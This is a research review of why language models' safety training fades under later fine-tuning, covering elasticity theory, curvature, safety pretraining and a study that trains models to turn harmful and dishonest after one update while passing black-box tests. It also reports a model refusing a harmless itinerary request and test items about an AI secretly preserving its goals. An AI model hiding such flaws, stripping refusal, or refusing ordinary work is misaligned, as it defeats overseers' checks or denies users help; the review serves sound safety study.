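Choosing moderate examples worked best, even compared with choosing at random, so the benefit did not come only from using less data. The examples with the strongest push often had very short answers where the assistant would normally have written more. In a separate test on general instructions, 3,000 strong examples raised Qwen 2.5's attack success rate from 2.1% to 18.4%, while 3,000 moderate ones raised it only to 5.8%. However, the rates varied widely between stages, and the method needs about 50% more computation.

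EWC helped much less in Llama, and on HarmBench it made that model slightly worse (31.0%, against 27.8% for ordinary fine-tuning). Bach and colleagues describe EWC as protecting the weights that matter for tasks. If the importance scores came from those tasks rather than from refusals, EWC was not set up to protect refusal in particular, and its failure is weak evidence about whether safety is a special case.

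Replay, another classic remedy, mixes old examples into new training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) tested it on simple artificial learners that had learned a norm from people and then received rewards only for completing tasks. Learners that trained only on their latest experience had broken the norm less than 0.1% of the time, but came to break it at least 99.9% of the time. A network that replayed all its experience broke it at most 0.01% of the time. Replay also preserved unwanted behaviour. When 2,000 rounds of task-only training came first, learners with full replay still broke the norm about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds with people.

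Results with language models are less consistent. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) proposes adding a few safety examples, chosen for their refusals and variety of topics, and reports strong gains at low cost. According to *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), however, adding safety examples does not reliably preserve safety across models. Teaching the behaviour earlier may also help, as it did in a single run reported in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026).

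### Whether losing refusal is ordinary forgetting

When a model stops refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data, this is in one sense catastrophic forgetting. As with other skills, the forgetting can be spurious, meaning that the model stops showing the behaviour but keeps the underlying ability. The more interesting claim is that refusal is no more fragile than a harmless behaviour taught equally late with the same amount of data.

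Some harmless skills do behave like refusal. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied models that had learned mathematical reasoning by repeating a small set of solutions many times. The models lost the skill under further fine-tuning, then regained it after brief training on chat answers unrelated to mathematics. This skill and refusal may have repetition in common. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* attributes the fragility of refusal to stock answers, which teach a model to answer very different harmful requests in nearly the same words. If that is right, more varied refusals should last longer even if the model learns them just as late.

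The results of Bach and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a single process of forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning left Llama with the highest attack success rate of the three models, but on average Llama did not forget the harmless tasks it learned during it. Qwen 3 had the lowest attack success rate and forgot the most, losing 18.5 points on those tasks. Selecting moderate examples protected refusal in both models, but protected the earlier tasks only in Qwen 3. The comparison is imperfect, because the tasks came after refusal and the models could already do some of them. Even so, a model can apparently forget one kind of behaviour learned late in training and keep another.

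Guo and colleagues found something similar in Qwen 2.5, which kept most of a newly learned skill with news articles through the kind of harmless training that destroyed refusal. That result and the Llama figures suggest that refusal can be more fragile than other skills learned late, while the instruction-following scores in Joshi and colleagues' experiment suggest the opposite. None of these studies gave equal training to refusal and the skill it was compared with.

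Other experiments match some of the conditions. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines both safety and mathematics learned through reinforcement learning, but then trains on code after mathematics and on other tasks after safety. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) compares how the same later training affects a change to refusal and a harmless change that shortens answers. But it removes refusal instead of teaching it, and makes both changes by editing the model. *CapTrack* (2026) notes that research on forgetting after alignment usually looks at a narrow set of behaviours, such as refusal, without examining how they interact with other behaviours.

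Any such comparison also needs a copy of the model that never learned the behaviour. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) trained models to be swayed less by cues in a prompt, then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions. The Gemma models seemed to lose between 19% and 45% of the improvement. But the same fine-tuning also made the original model, which had never had the first training, easier to sway. When that change was subtracted, the loss was indistinguishable from zero.

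Researchers could test this directly by training one model, in a single stage, to decline both harmful requests and harmless requests about an arbitrary topic such as gardening. Both sets would have the same number of examples and the same wording for refusals, and the later fine-tuning would include neither. If both habits faded at the same rate, late training and stock answers would be enough to explain why refusal is fragile. If the model started answering gardening questions before harmful ones, its refusal of harmful requests would probably be getting extra support from pretraining, where models learn to recognise harm and see people refuse to help with it.

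## Theories of why late safety training is easily undone

Further training, even on harmless data, weakens refusal so easily that several researchers have looked for a mathematical explanation. They attribute it to different causes, including the small amount of safety data, the uniformity of refusals and the way training paths curve. In most of their theories, the order of training matters less than one might expect.

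### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) treats training as data compression. Learning to predict a dataset amounts to learning to compress it, because the more probable a model considers the next piece of text, the fewer bits it needs to encode it. Text given a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and text given 1/2 takes 1 bit. A model of limited size has to share its capacity among all its training data, and the largest dataset dominates.

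Their theorem concerns a large dataset (pretraining), a small one (safety training) and a still smaller amount of new data (later fine-tuning). It assumes that the three are statistically independent and that text probabilities in each follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, with a few very common texts and many rare ones. Leaving out a constant factor, the new data then change the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to its size:

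pretraining size × change in fit to pretraining = safety size × change in fit to safety

Ji and colleagues compare a model's fit to its pretraining and safety examples to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring, here the safety examples, further. If a model had 1,000,000 pretraining examples and 1,000 safety examples, new data that changed its fit to the pretraining examples by 0.001 would change its fit to the safety examples by 1. They call the resulting tendency to return to pretrained behaviour elasticity.

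The theorem supports the paper's claim about the relative size of the changes better than its claim about their direction. The paper defines fit as a constant minus the compression rate, and a lower compression rate means better compression. The proven increases in fit should therefore mean that the model fits both earlier datasets better, but the paper interprets them as a loss.

The proof does not depend on the order of training, because it treats the model as if it compressed all three datasets at once. On this theory, safety is fragile because there is little safety data, not because the model learned safety late.

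#### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues expected from the theory that models would show resistance, meaning that pushing a model back towards its pretrained behaviour is easier than pushing it further away. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets, saving a copy after each third of the data. They trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 backwards against 0.2327 forwards in one comparison with safety data in Llama 2 13B. The loss also depends on how predictable the imitated answers are, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean that the model changed more easily.

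They also expected rebound, in which a more thoroughly aligned model returns to its pretrained behaviour faster. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The same thing happened when the models learned to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. Safety also fell faster at first in larger Qwen models, and in later checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small model whose developers released versions from throughout pretraining.

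#### Whether faster rebound follows

Faster rebound in more strongly aligned models does not follow from the theorem. In these experiments, stronger alignment meant more safety data, and a larger dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring. The proof also gives the effect of each new example separately for the two datasets, when pretraining is much larger than safety training:

change in fit to safety ∝ 1 ÷ pretraining size

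change in fit to pretraining ∝ safety size ÷ (pretraining size)²

The first line does not include the amount of safety data. The table applies both lines to the invented model and counts the change in its fit to the safety data as 1 unit.

| Safety examples | Pretraining examples | Change in fit to safety | Change in fit to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.01 |

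Ten times as much safety data narrows the gap between the two changes, but only because the fit to pretraining changes more, so safety should fade as fast as before. By the same formula, a model with more pretraining should lose safety more slowly, but TinyLlama lost it faster with more pretraining.

As Bach and colleagues restate the argument for rebound, deeper alignment moves the model further from its stable pretrained state, so a stronger force pulls it back. This adds the assumption that the force grows with distance, as it does in a spring. But the theorem depends only on the sizes of the datasets and does not include that distance. Rebound is therefore an experimental finding that needs its own explanation.

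### Narrow answers and leftover training

The finding may not be general either. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained base models on safe answers for different lengths of time, then on unsafe ones. The models quickly returned to their original level of safety no matter how long the first stage had lasted.

Their theory describes how a small amount of supervised fine-tuning changes the probability p of a safe answer. It assumes that the way learning one example affects the others stays roughly constant. The fine-tuning data push p up or down, depending on whether they resemble the model's safe or unsafe answers. There is also a pull that does not depend on the data. In the simplest version of the theory, where learning about one word does not affect any other, this pull is

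pull = p × (1 − p) × [(1 − p) × narrowness of unsafe answers − p × narrowness of safe answers]

Narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words. It is 1 if answers of that kind always continue with the same word, and 0.1 if ten words are equally likely. Suppose p is 0.9 and the narrowness of unsafe answers is 0.1. If every refusal uses the same words, the bracket is 0.01 − 0.9 = −0.89. A negative value means a pull towards unsafe answers. If refusals vary as much as unsafe answers do, the bracket is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, and the pull is about a tenth as strong.

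When both kinds of answer are equally varied, the pull is strongest at a p of about 0.79 and disappears as p approaches 1, so this formula does not imply that the safest models are the most fragile.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of narrow training data by teaching models to refuse with four datasets, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. When compared at equal levels of safety, models trained on narrower data lost safety faster, whether the later training used unsafe answers or harmless instructions. This supports the suggestion in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that stock answers make refusal fragile.

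They also took copies of the models whose safety had fallen back to its original level and retrained them on safe answers. The longer a model's first round of safety training had been, the faster its safety returned. Some effect of that first round must have survived without showing in the models' behaviour, and elasticity alone does not explain it. This partly supplies a control that was missing from the experiments that restored refusal with ten examples, because these copies were equally safe before retraining but had received different amounts of safety training. However, the retraining used the same kind of data as the first round, so the models may have retained those particular answers rather than a general mechanism for refusing.

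Huang and colleagues could not measure the pull itself in models of this size. Their experiments show only that safety rises and falls as the theory predicts.

### Paths that bend towards sensitive directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that harmless training bends towards the directions in the weights that safety depends on, though it may well start at right angles to them. Without this bending, harmless training should hardly affect safety if safety depends on only a few directions among billions of weights, because an unrelated update would be nearly at right angles to all of them.

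The argument relies on curvature, which measures how quickly a slope steepens. Imagine a model with two weights, a and b, both starting at zero. Safety training has already minimised the safety loss, and the model now learns a new task:

safety loss = 50a²

task loss = 0.2ab − b

The safety loss curves sharply along a, where a move of 0.1 raises it by 0.5, and is flat along b. At the start, changing a does not affect the task loss, so training raises only b. Once b is above zero, lowering a also reduces the task loss, because that loss contains the term 0.2ab. After a short training time t, b is about t and a is about −0.1t².

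| Training time | b | a | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.006 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.025 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

Each doubling of the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this law for early training:

safety loss grows at least in proportion to sharpness × bend² × time⁴

Sharpness is the curvature of the safety loss in the sensitive directions (100 in the example). Bend is how strongly the task's curvature turns the path towards those directions (0.2 in the example).

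The proof requires sensitivity to be concentrated in a few directions, the first update to be nearly at right angles to them, and the training path to bend. It also treats training as a smooth path rather than a series of steps. The loss of safety, which Springer and colleagues call inevitable, is inevitable only if these conditions hold. The law's fourth-power growth also starts more slowly than they suggest. When an update overlaps with the sensitive directions from the beginning, the loss grows with the square of time, which is faster at first. Immediate failure would therefore suggest direct overlap, while bending would cause a delay followed by a steep rise.

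#### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues measured curvature with 100 safe answers and found it concentrated in a few directions in every layer. Some concentration was unavoidable with this method because they worked with 4,096 dimensions at a time, and if each answer contributed one gradient, at most 100 of those dimensions could show any curvature.

They then fine-tuned two small assistants on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, which measures how far each weight change extended into the sharp directions. A judge model rated how harmful the answers were, from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the ratings.

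| Fine-tuning data | Qwen 3 1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Conversation summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the overlap score was generally low for harmless data and high for bad advice and harmful examples. But training on mathematics, which Springer and colleagues class as harmless data with low overlap, made Qwen nearly as harmful as training on bad medical advice did. With LoRA, the score did not track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but training Llama on mathematics or summaries with LoRA did not make it more harmful.

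The overlap score depends on where the weights ended up, so it can't show whether their path bent. Springer and colleagues did not measure the bend, which they consider too computationally demanding. They also did not plot safety loss against time to test the fourth-power law.

Measurements by Guo and colleagues only partly fit the theory, which requires some sharp directions when fine-tuning starts. The measurements showed that safety training substantially reduced the curvature for refusals. Sharp directions could still exist in a model that is flatter overall, but safety training evidently does not simply add sharpness.

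### Limited room for separate features

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, represents safety and each skill as a direction in a model's activations rather than its weights. The alignment tax is the ability a model loses when it becomes safer, and Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space spanned by the skills. For a single skill, this is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. At 60 degrees, the tax rate is 0.5² = 0.25, and a developer who allows no change in the skill can still achieve √(1 − 0.25), or 87%, of the safety gain otherwise possible.

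A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so some unrelated features overlap just because space is limited. Young therefore splits the tax rate in two:

tax rate ≈ irreducible part + number of accidentally overlapping skills ÷ width

Width is the number of activations in a layer. If the irreducible part of the tax rate is 0.04 and 200 skills overlap with safety by accident, the rate is 0.24 at a width of 1,000 and 0.06 at a width of 10,000. This reduction disappears if the number of such skills grows as fast as the width, since 2,000 skills at a width of 10,000 would return the rate to 0.24.

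Some of the overlap comes from the tasks themselves, so making the model wider would not remove it. Young's example is persuasive writing, which uses the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does.

The tax rate measures how strongly safety and a skill are connected, but not whether they conflict. In Young's equations, the rate is 1 both at an angle of 0 degrees, where safety and the skill rise and fall together, and at 180 degrees, where every gain in one is a loss in the other. Young treats this as a drawback, which is right only at 180 degrees. At an angle near zero, safety would be load-bearing, because removing it would also remove the skill.

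If Young is right about accidental overlap, wider models should be able to separate safety from most abilities more cleanly, leaving only the connections that come from the tasks themselves. Adding or erasing refusal would then do less damage to other abilities, so safety would become more detachable as models grow. Erasing refusal hardly affected knowledge or mathematics in the largest Llama 3 model that Arditi and colleagues tested, which is consistent with this, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend with width.

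Young reports no experiments and does not count earlier findings that fit the theory as evidence for it. The theory assumes that linear directions capture safety and skills, that changes are small, and that accidental overlaps are random. Real models learn more organised representations, so even if the tax falls with model width, it may not fall at the rate the theory predicts.

### Basins

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, moved the weights of Llama, Qwen and Mistral assistants in random directions, repeatedly testing knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusal. Each ability stayed nearly constant up to some distance and then collapsed, so the loss for each ability forms a basin with a flat floor and steep walls. Chen and colleagues propose that pretraining creates a large basin for basic abilities, and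 that later training creates smaller basins inside it for safety and other specific skills.

In this theory, a model that leaves the safety basin but stays in the larger one is unsafe but still capable. Only Mistral clearly fit this description. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as large as the basic one, and the programming basin was smaller than both. Random damage to those two models would therefore not remove refusal before it removed other abilities, so safety is not simply more delicate than they are.

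Fine-tuning moves weights in particular directions rather than at random. In Qwen, the basin was narrower in the direction of training on general instructions than in random directions. In the direction of training on harmful examples, all the abilities collapsed quickly, and the model answered only with phrases such as "Sure, here is". This seems to conflict with the evidence that models can lose refusal and keep their knowledge. But Chen and colleagues scaled each fine-tuning direction to the same length as the random ones, so the collapse may occur well beyond the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights.

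They also prove that a wide basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, even the most harmful. The guarantee applies to a model whose weights carry random noise, with performance averaged over the noise and scored from 0 to 1:

change in score ≤ distance moved ÷ (2.5 × size of the noise)

Qwen tolerated noise of 0.003 on the safety test, so the limit guarantees nothing once the weights have moved a distance of 0.0075. Changing each of its 7 billion weights by one millionth moves them a distance of about 0.08. Chen and colleagues report that basins can easily be made five times wider, but the guarantee would still be far too weak for ordinary fine-tuning.

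### Same behaviour, different response to training

Two models can behave identically and still respond differently to the same update. For example, a model might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. Its output equals its input whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. If both versions take one training step that pushes the output up, with an input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each weight increases by 0.1 times the value of the other. The first version's weights become 1.1 and 1.1, and its output rises to 1.21. The second version's weights become 10.01 and 1.1, and its output rises to about 11.

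*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) generalises this example. Under mild conditions, for any network that gives no forbidden answers and any set of training data, there is another network that behaves identically now but gives a forbidden answer after one training step on that data. Black-box tests, which examine only inputs and outputs, can't distinguish the two, however many questions they include. Bakman and colleagues state in a short version of the paper that, with a layer of h hidden units, a single step can make the network give up to h − 1 forbidden answers.

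They also trained language models to have this flaw. The training rewarded the model for good answers with its current weights and for bad answers with the weights it would have after one training step on 32 harmless instructions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Model and test | Before | After one step on those instructions | After one step on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, safe answers to harmful requests | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
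| Fragile model, safe answers to harmful requests | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |
| Ordinary model, correct trivia answers | 58.8% | 58.2% | 57.8% |
| Fragile model, correct trivia answers | 54.9% | 6.2% | 54.9% |

The trivia questions tested honesty, because the fragile model had learned to give deliberately false answers after the update. Other instructions from the same collection also triggered the flaw, but mathematics mostly did not. When the researchers trained only a low-rank change to the model, the number of random sequences it could hide grew roughly in line with the change's rank.

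These results limit what safety tests can establish, but they do not explain why ordinary safety training is easy to undo. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that such extreme fragility arises without deliberate training, and one training step hardly affected the ordinary model. The theorem still means that refusing every test request is no evidence that a model will keep refusing after fine-tuning. To find out, researchers have to update a copy of the model and test it again, or examine the weights.

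### Observations that would separate the theories

Elasticity, bending paths and narrow answers all offer reasons for safety to fade, but they lead to different expectations.

| Experiment | Elasticity | Bending paths | Narrow answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach refusal and a harmless habit with equally many examples | Both fade equally | The habit with sharper curvature and a stronger bend fades faster | The habit with more uniform answers fades faster |
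| Fine-tune on two harmless datasets of equal size | Equal loss of safety | More loss where the path bends more | More loss where the data resemble unsafe answers |
| Double a short period of fine-tuning on new data | Twice the change | 16 times the loss | No fixed ratio |
| Teach the same safety examples earlier | No difference | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

Existing evidence counts against the simplest form of elasticity. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, harmless examples that had a strong effect on the weights weakened refusal more than the same number of examples with a moderate effect, so the content of the new data must matter as well as the amount. The original theorem does not account for content, so Bach and colleagues extend elasticity to individual examples.

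The doubling experiment would take little compute. Researchers would fine-tune a model with very small steps and record the probability it gives to a fixed set of refusals. The attack success rate would be unsuitable because it can stay at zero while that probability falls, then jump once compliance becomes more likely than refusal. A 16-fold increase in loss with each doubling would support bending, while a fourfold increase would point to direct overlap with the sensitive directions.

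Young's theory concerns what else a model loses along with refusal, not how fast refusal fades, so it is compatible with Ji and colleagues' finding that larger models lose safety faster. If both are right, large models would lose refusal quickly and keep nearly everything else. To test Young's theory, researchers could train models of several widths on the same data, erase refusal from each and measure the damage to individual skills. Damage caused by accidental overlap would shrink as models get wider, while damage that levels off above zero would identify skills that stay connected to safety in models of any size.

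## Teaching safety during pretraining

If refusal is fragile because models learn it late, teaching it earlier should make it last longer, although elasticity predicts no difference. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by adding safety material to the pretraining text.

### Changing the text a model learns from

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and altered the harmful ones before pretraining SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Another model rewrote the milder documents to keep the facts but explain the harm. For example, it rewrote a web page showing a postcard of a lynching so that a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the history behind it. Documents rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. The researchers then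 turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

They also scattered a warning tag through unsafe text, at about 5% of positions. SafeBeam, a method for choosing words as the model writes, uses this tag. At each step, it estimates how likely the tag is to come next after each of several possible continuations, then discards the half where the tag is most likely. If four continuations had tag probabilities of 60%, 30%, 5% and 1%, it would discard the first two and choose between the others in the usual way.

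The paper's main result is that, after fine-tuning on school mathematics, the attack success rate was 38.8% for the model with ordinary pretraining and 8.4% for the model with safety pretraining. Before this fine-tuning, every model, including the one pretrained on unaltered text, had also had ordinary safety training, and Maini and colleagues describe the rates at that point as near zero. The comparison therefore shows how much refusal survived harmless fine-tuning.

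The table shows how the rate after mathematics training changed as Maini and colleagues added each kind of material.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest and rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral articles added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | about 8% |

The last step probably relies on both the tags and SafeBeam, which anyone with the weights can switch off. Maini and colleagues do not say outright that SafeBeam contributes, but *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tags have much less effect without it. The 20.0% figure is therefore a better guide to how much the altered text changed the model's own behaviour.

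Maini and colleagues argue that post-training fails because it cannot remove unsafe patterns learned in pretraining. The second row of the table counts against this, because the model trained only on the safest documents had learned the fewest such patterns yet lost the most refusal. They suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. This explanation fits better with the evidence that refusal uses an existing ability to recognise harm. But the difference is only five percentage points and seems to come from one model of each kind.

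Most of these comparisons don't separate the stage of training from the amount of safety material. A model pretrained on refusal dialogues has also had more practice refusing. The tag experiment comes closest to testing the stage, because Maini and colleagues also tried introducing tags only during the fine-tuning that followed pretraining. After mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time on that model, compared with about 8% on the model that had tags in pretraining. But the model with tags in pretraining also had them in fine-tuning, and saw far more of them in total.

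SafeLM's low rate may also be partly due to a general tendency to refuse. Maini and colleagues did not find this tendency on harmless requests that sound alarming. But when Li and colleagues tested SafeLM on everyday requests, it scored 88.7% for helpfulness, compared with 93.7% for their own conventionally trained model, and it followed precise instructions about half as often. It declined to write a travel itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, saying the style was not culturally appropriate. The two models had different post-training, so the pretraining text may not have caused these differences.

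### Starting earlier or later

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the same materials and model size. They trained each model on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten documents and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of those tokens, or never. Until that point the models trained only on safe documents, so the "never" model trained on safe documents throughout, not on ordinary web text.

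The starting point that gave the safest model depended on the decoding method, as the table shows. In ordinary decoding, the model sampled each token from the ten most probable.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After ordinary safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Requests with an optimised nonsense suffix | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

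The entry for ordinary decoding after mathematics fine-tuning is uncertain. The paper's abstract gives a range of 20% to 60%, its main text roughly 20%, and a figure caption 0% or 20%. All three include 20%, but the abstract also includes later starts and the caption an earlier one. An early start makes sense for SafeBeam, because the method depends on how well the model predicts the tag, and starting early gives the model more training in predicting it.

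Starting safety training at the beginning of pretraining did not harm other skills. Average accuracy on seven tests was 37.2% for models that started at 0% of pretraining and 35.6% for those that started at 60%. On trivia questions, the scores were 12.7% and 5.8%. Rewritten documents keep facts that are lost when training uses only safe documents, which may explain the higher trivia scores.

Sam and colleagues also trained probes to tell safe text from harmful text. The probes worked better the earlier the safety material began, especially with tags in the text. The researchers suggest that a delayed start helps because the model first forms stable representations, into which safety can then integrate more deeply. The probe results don't support this explanation very well. Models given safety material from the start (0%) separated harmful text most cleanly in their activations, but under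 ordinary decoding they were usually not the safest. A model can evidently recognise harm clearly without reliably refusing, as was also true of the Olmo 3 assistant.

The larger difficulty is that timing and dose vary together. Once the safety material begins, it continues to the end of pretraining. A model that starts at 60% has 240 billion tokens left, so it receives 40% as much safety material as a model that starts at 0%, assuming the material makes up a constant share of the text. It has also gone without harmful subject matter for the first 360 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that timing must matter too, because more safety text did not consistently give safer models. This result rules out the possibility that more is always better, but a medium dose could still be best regardless of when the model receives it.

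The study also can't show whether safety learned early lasts without further safety training, since every model that received safety material was still receiving it when pretraining ended. For the same reason, it doesn't test for critical periods like those found in image classifiers. Researchers could test whether early or recent training matters more by giving each model the same 50 billion tokens of safety text in a different window of pretraining, with ordinary text before and after. The model with the earliest window should lose the least safety in later fine-tuning if early learning lasts longer, and the most if recent training matters more.

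### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining text also describes AI systems, often as dangerous or deceitful. Under the persona selection model, post-training selects a character learned during pretraining, so these descriptions could affect how an assistant behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters. For some models, about 1% of the text consisted of invented articles, lectures and stories in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts well or badly.

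They measured misalignment with questions offering two courses of action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned option on questions that the invented documents had covered. The final column gives results after identical post-training, without background instructions.

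| AI-related text in pretraining | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Mostly filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| AI behaving badly, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| AI behaving badly, at the very end | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| AI behaving well, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| AI behaving well, in midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| AI behaving well, at the very end | 0.9% | 15.2% |

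The base model that saw good examples throughout pretraining scored 35.5 points below the ordinary one. After post-training the difference was 21.7 points, so about three fifths of the effect remained. The share rose to four fifths, or 28.6 points, when the researchers told the post-trained models that they were AI assistants, which is closer to what they had told the base models. Without that instruction, the difference on questions that none of the invented documents had covered fell from 33.7 points before post-training to 19.6 after it.

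The effects of bad examples did not persist in the same way. A model trained on them throughout pretraining was safer after post-training than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can target a behaviour more easily if the model already represents it well. The poor results of SafeLM's safest-only version are consistent with this. But the explanation is incomplete, because bad examples at the very end of pretraining did make the finished assistant worse.

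This study comes closer than that of Sam and colleagues to separating timing from dose. Models that received good examples only in midtraining got the same 500 million tokens of them as models that received them at the very end. The later dose had a larger effect on the base model and left the finished assistant safer. Spreading 11 times as much material over all of pretraining was only slightly better than the later dose. These results don't suggest that safety lasts longer the earlier a model learns it. However, the researchers trained each variant only once, at a cost of about $35,000 each.

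Post-training was also a weak test of whether the effect lasts. Its safety data covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, but not AI systems that deceive or seek power, so it was unlikely to overwrite what the model had learned about those systems. More thorough post-training may make the special text unnecessary. The Allen Institute's own 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, close to the best of these models, though it differs from them in many other ways.

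Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment rates generally stayed at their post-training levels. This is evidence of durability and against elasticity, which would predict a return towards each base model's behaviour. But the rates also stayed the same in the models without good examples, so the test does not show that safety from pretraining is more durable than safety from post-training. In another test, the good examples failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

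Results from larger models are little more encouraging. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on up to a billion tokens of alignment documents. In some experiments, the researchers wanted a model to follow several rules but demonstrated only some of them. Models robustly learned only the rules demonstrated during midtraining or post-training. The researchers conclude that there is not yet enough public evidence to say that such documents solve the core difficulties of aligning powerful systems.

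### Teaching a model to check its own text

Li and colleagues taught the model a behaviour rather than facts or attitudes. In their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, a small classifier reads the pretraining text in passages of up to 100 words and adds a verdict after each one, either "safe" or "unsafe" with the type of harm. The end-of-document marker follows each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. Post-training uses example answers that contain the same kind of verdicts, plus a verdict on the user's request before the answer begins. The finished assistant writes these verdicts as it answers and can stop partway if the answer has turned harmful.

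The protection holds only while the developer controls both fine-tuning and use. Li and colleagues assume a company that lets customers fine-tune a model without releasing its weights, and that mixes about 30 of its own post-training examples into each customer's data. Whenever the model is used, the company also supplies the opening of a verdict, which the model has to complete. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning, with and without these two measures.

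| Fine-tuning data | With the developer's measures | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.00% | 20.75% |
| Harmful examples | 7.00% | 79.50% |

Someone who downloads the weights can leave out both measures, and harmful fine-tuning then removes most of the protection. Another version of the method, which adds to each verdict a short hint about what comes next, did no better. Its rate rose from 0% to 33.5% after mathematics training without the measures.

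The method does look strong under the developer's control. After harmful fine-tuning, SafeLM and a conventionally trained model both had rates above 75%, even though Li and colleagues had mixed some of each model's own post-training examples into the data. Those examples alone are not enough. The second measure, prompting for verdicts, benefited only the new method because the conventional model had no verdicts to prompt. Li and colleagues removed the two measures together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

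#### An invented world of medicine

To show why safe text might not be enough, Li and colleagues built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial collection of facts about 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 effects, some of them harmful. A fact can run forwards, from a drug to its effect, or in reverse, from an effect to a drug that causes it. Forward questions about harmful effects are allowed, since patients need to know about side effects. Only reverse questions about harmful effects, which ask which drug would cause them, are forbidden.

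The researchers pretrained models with 135 million parameters on five versions of this world. The baseline included every kind of fact. The second version left out the reversed harmful facts, and the third left out harmful effects altogether. The fourth rewrote the reversed harmful facts with a warning that they described dangerous behaviour. The fifth added safety verdicts to the facts in the second. All the models learned in post-training to refuse forbidden questions, so the researchers tested them by trying to get around refusal, either by supplying the first word of an answer or by fine-tuning the model on harmless examples.

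| Pretraining text | Attack success with a supplied opening | Attack success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed harmful facts removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| All harmful effects removed | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Reversed harmful facts rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Reversed harmful facts removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The model in the first row had never trained on a harmful fact in reverse. It had learned which drugs cause harmful effects, and it had learned from safe facts that such statements can be reversed. Combining these two harmless abilities let it answer many forbidden questions, so removing every dangerous sentence from its training data did not remove the dangerous ability.

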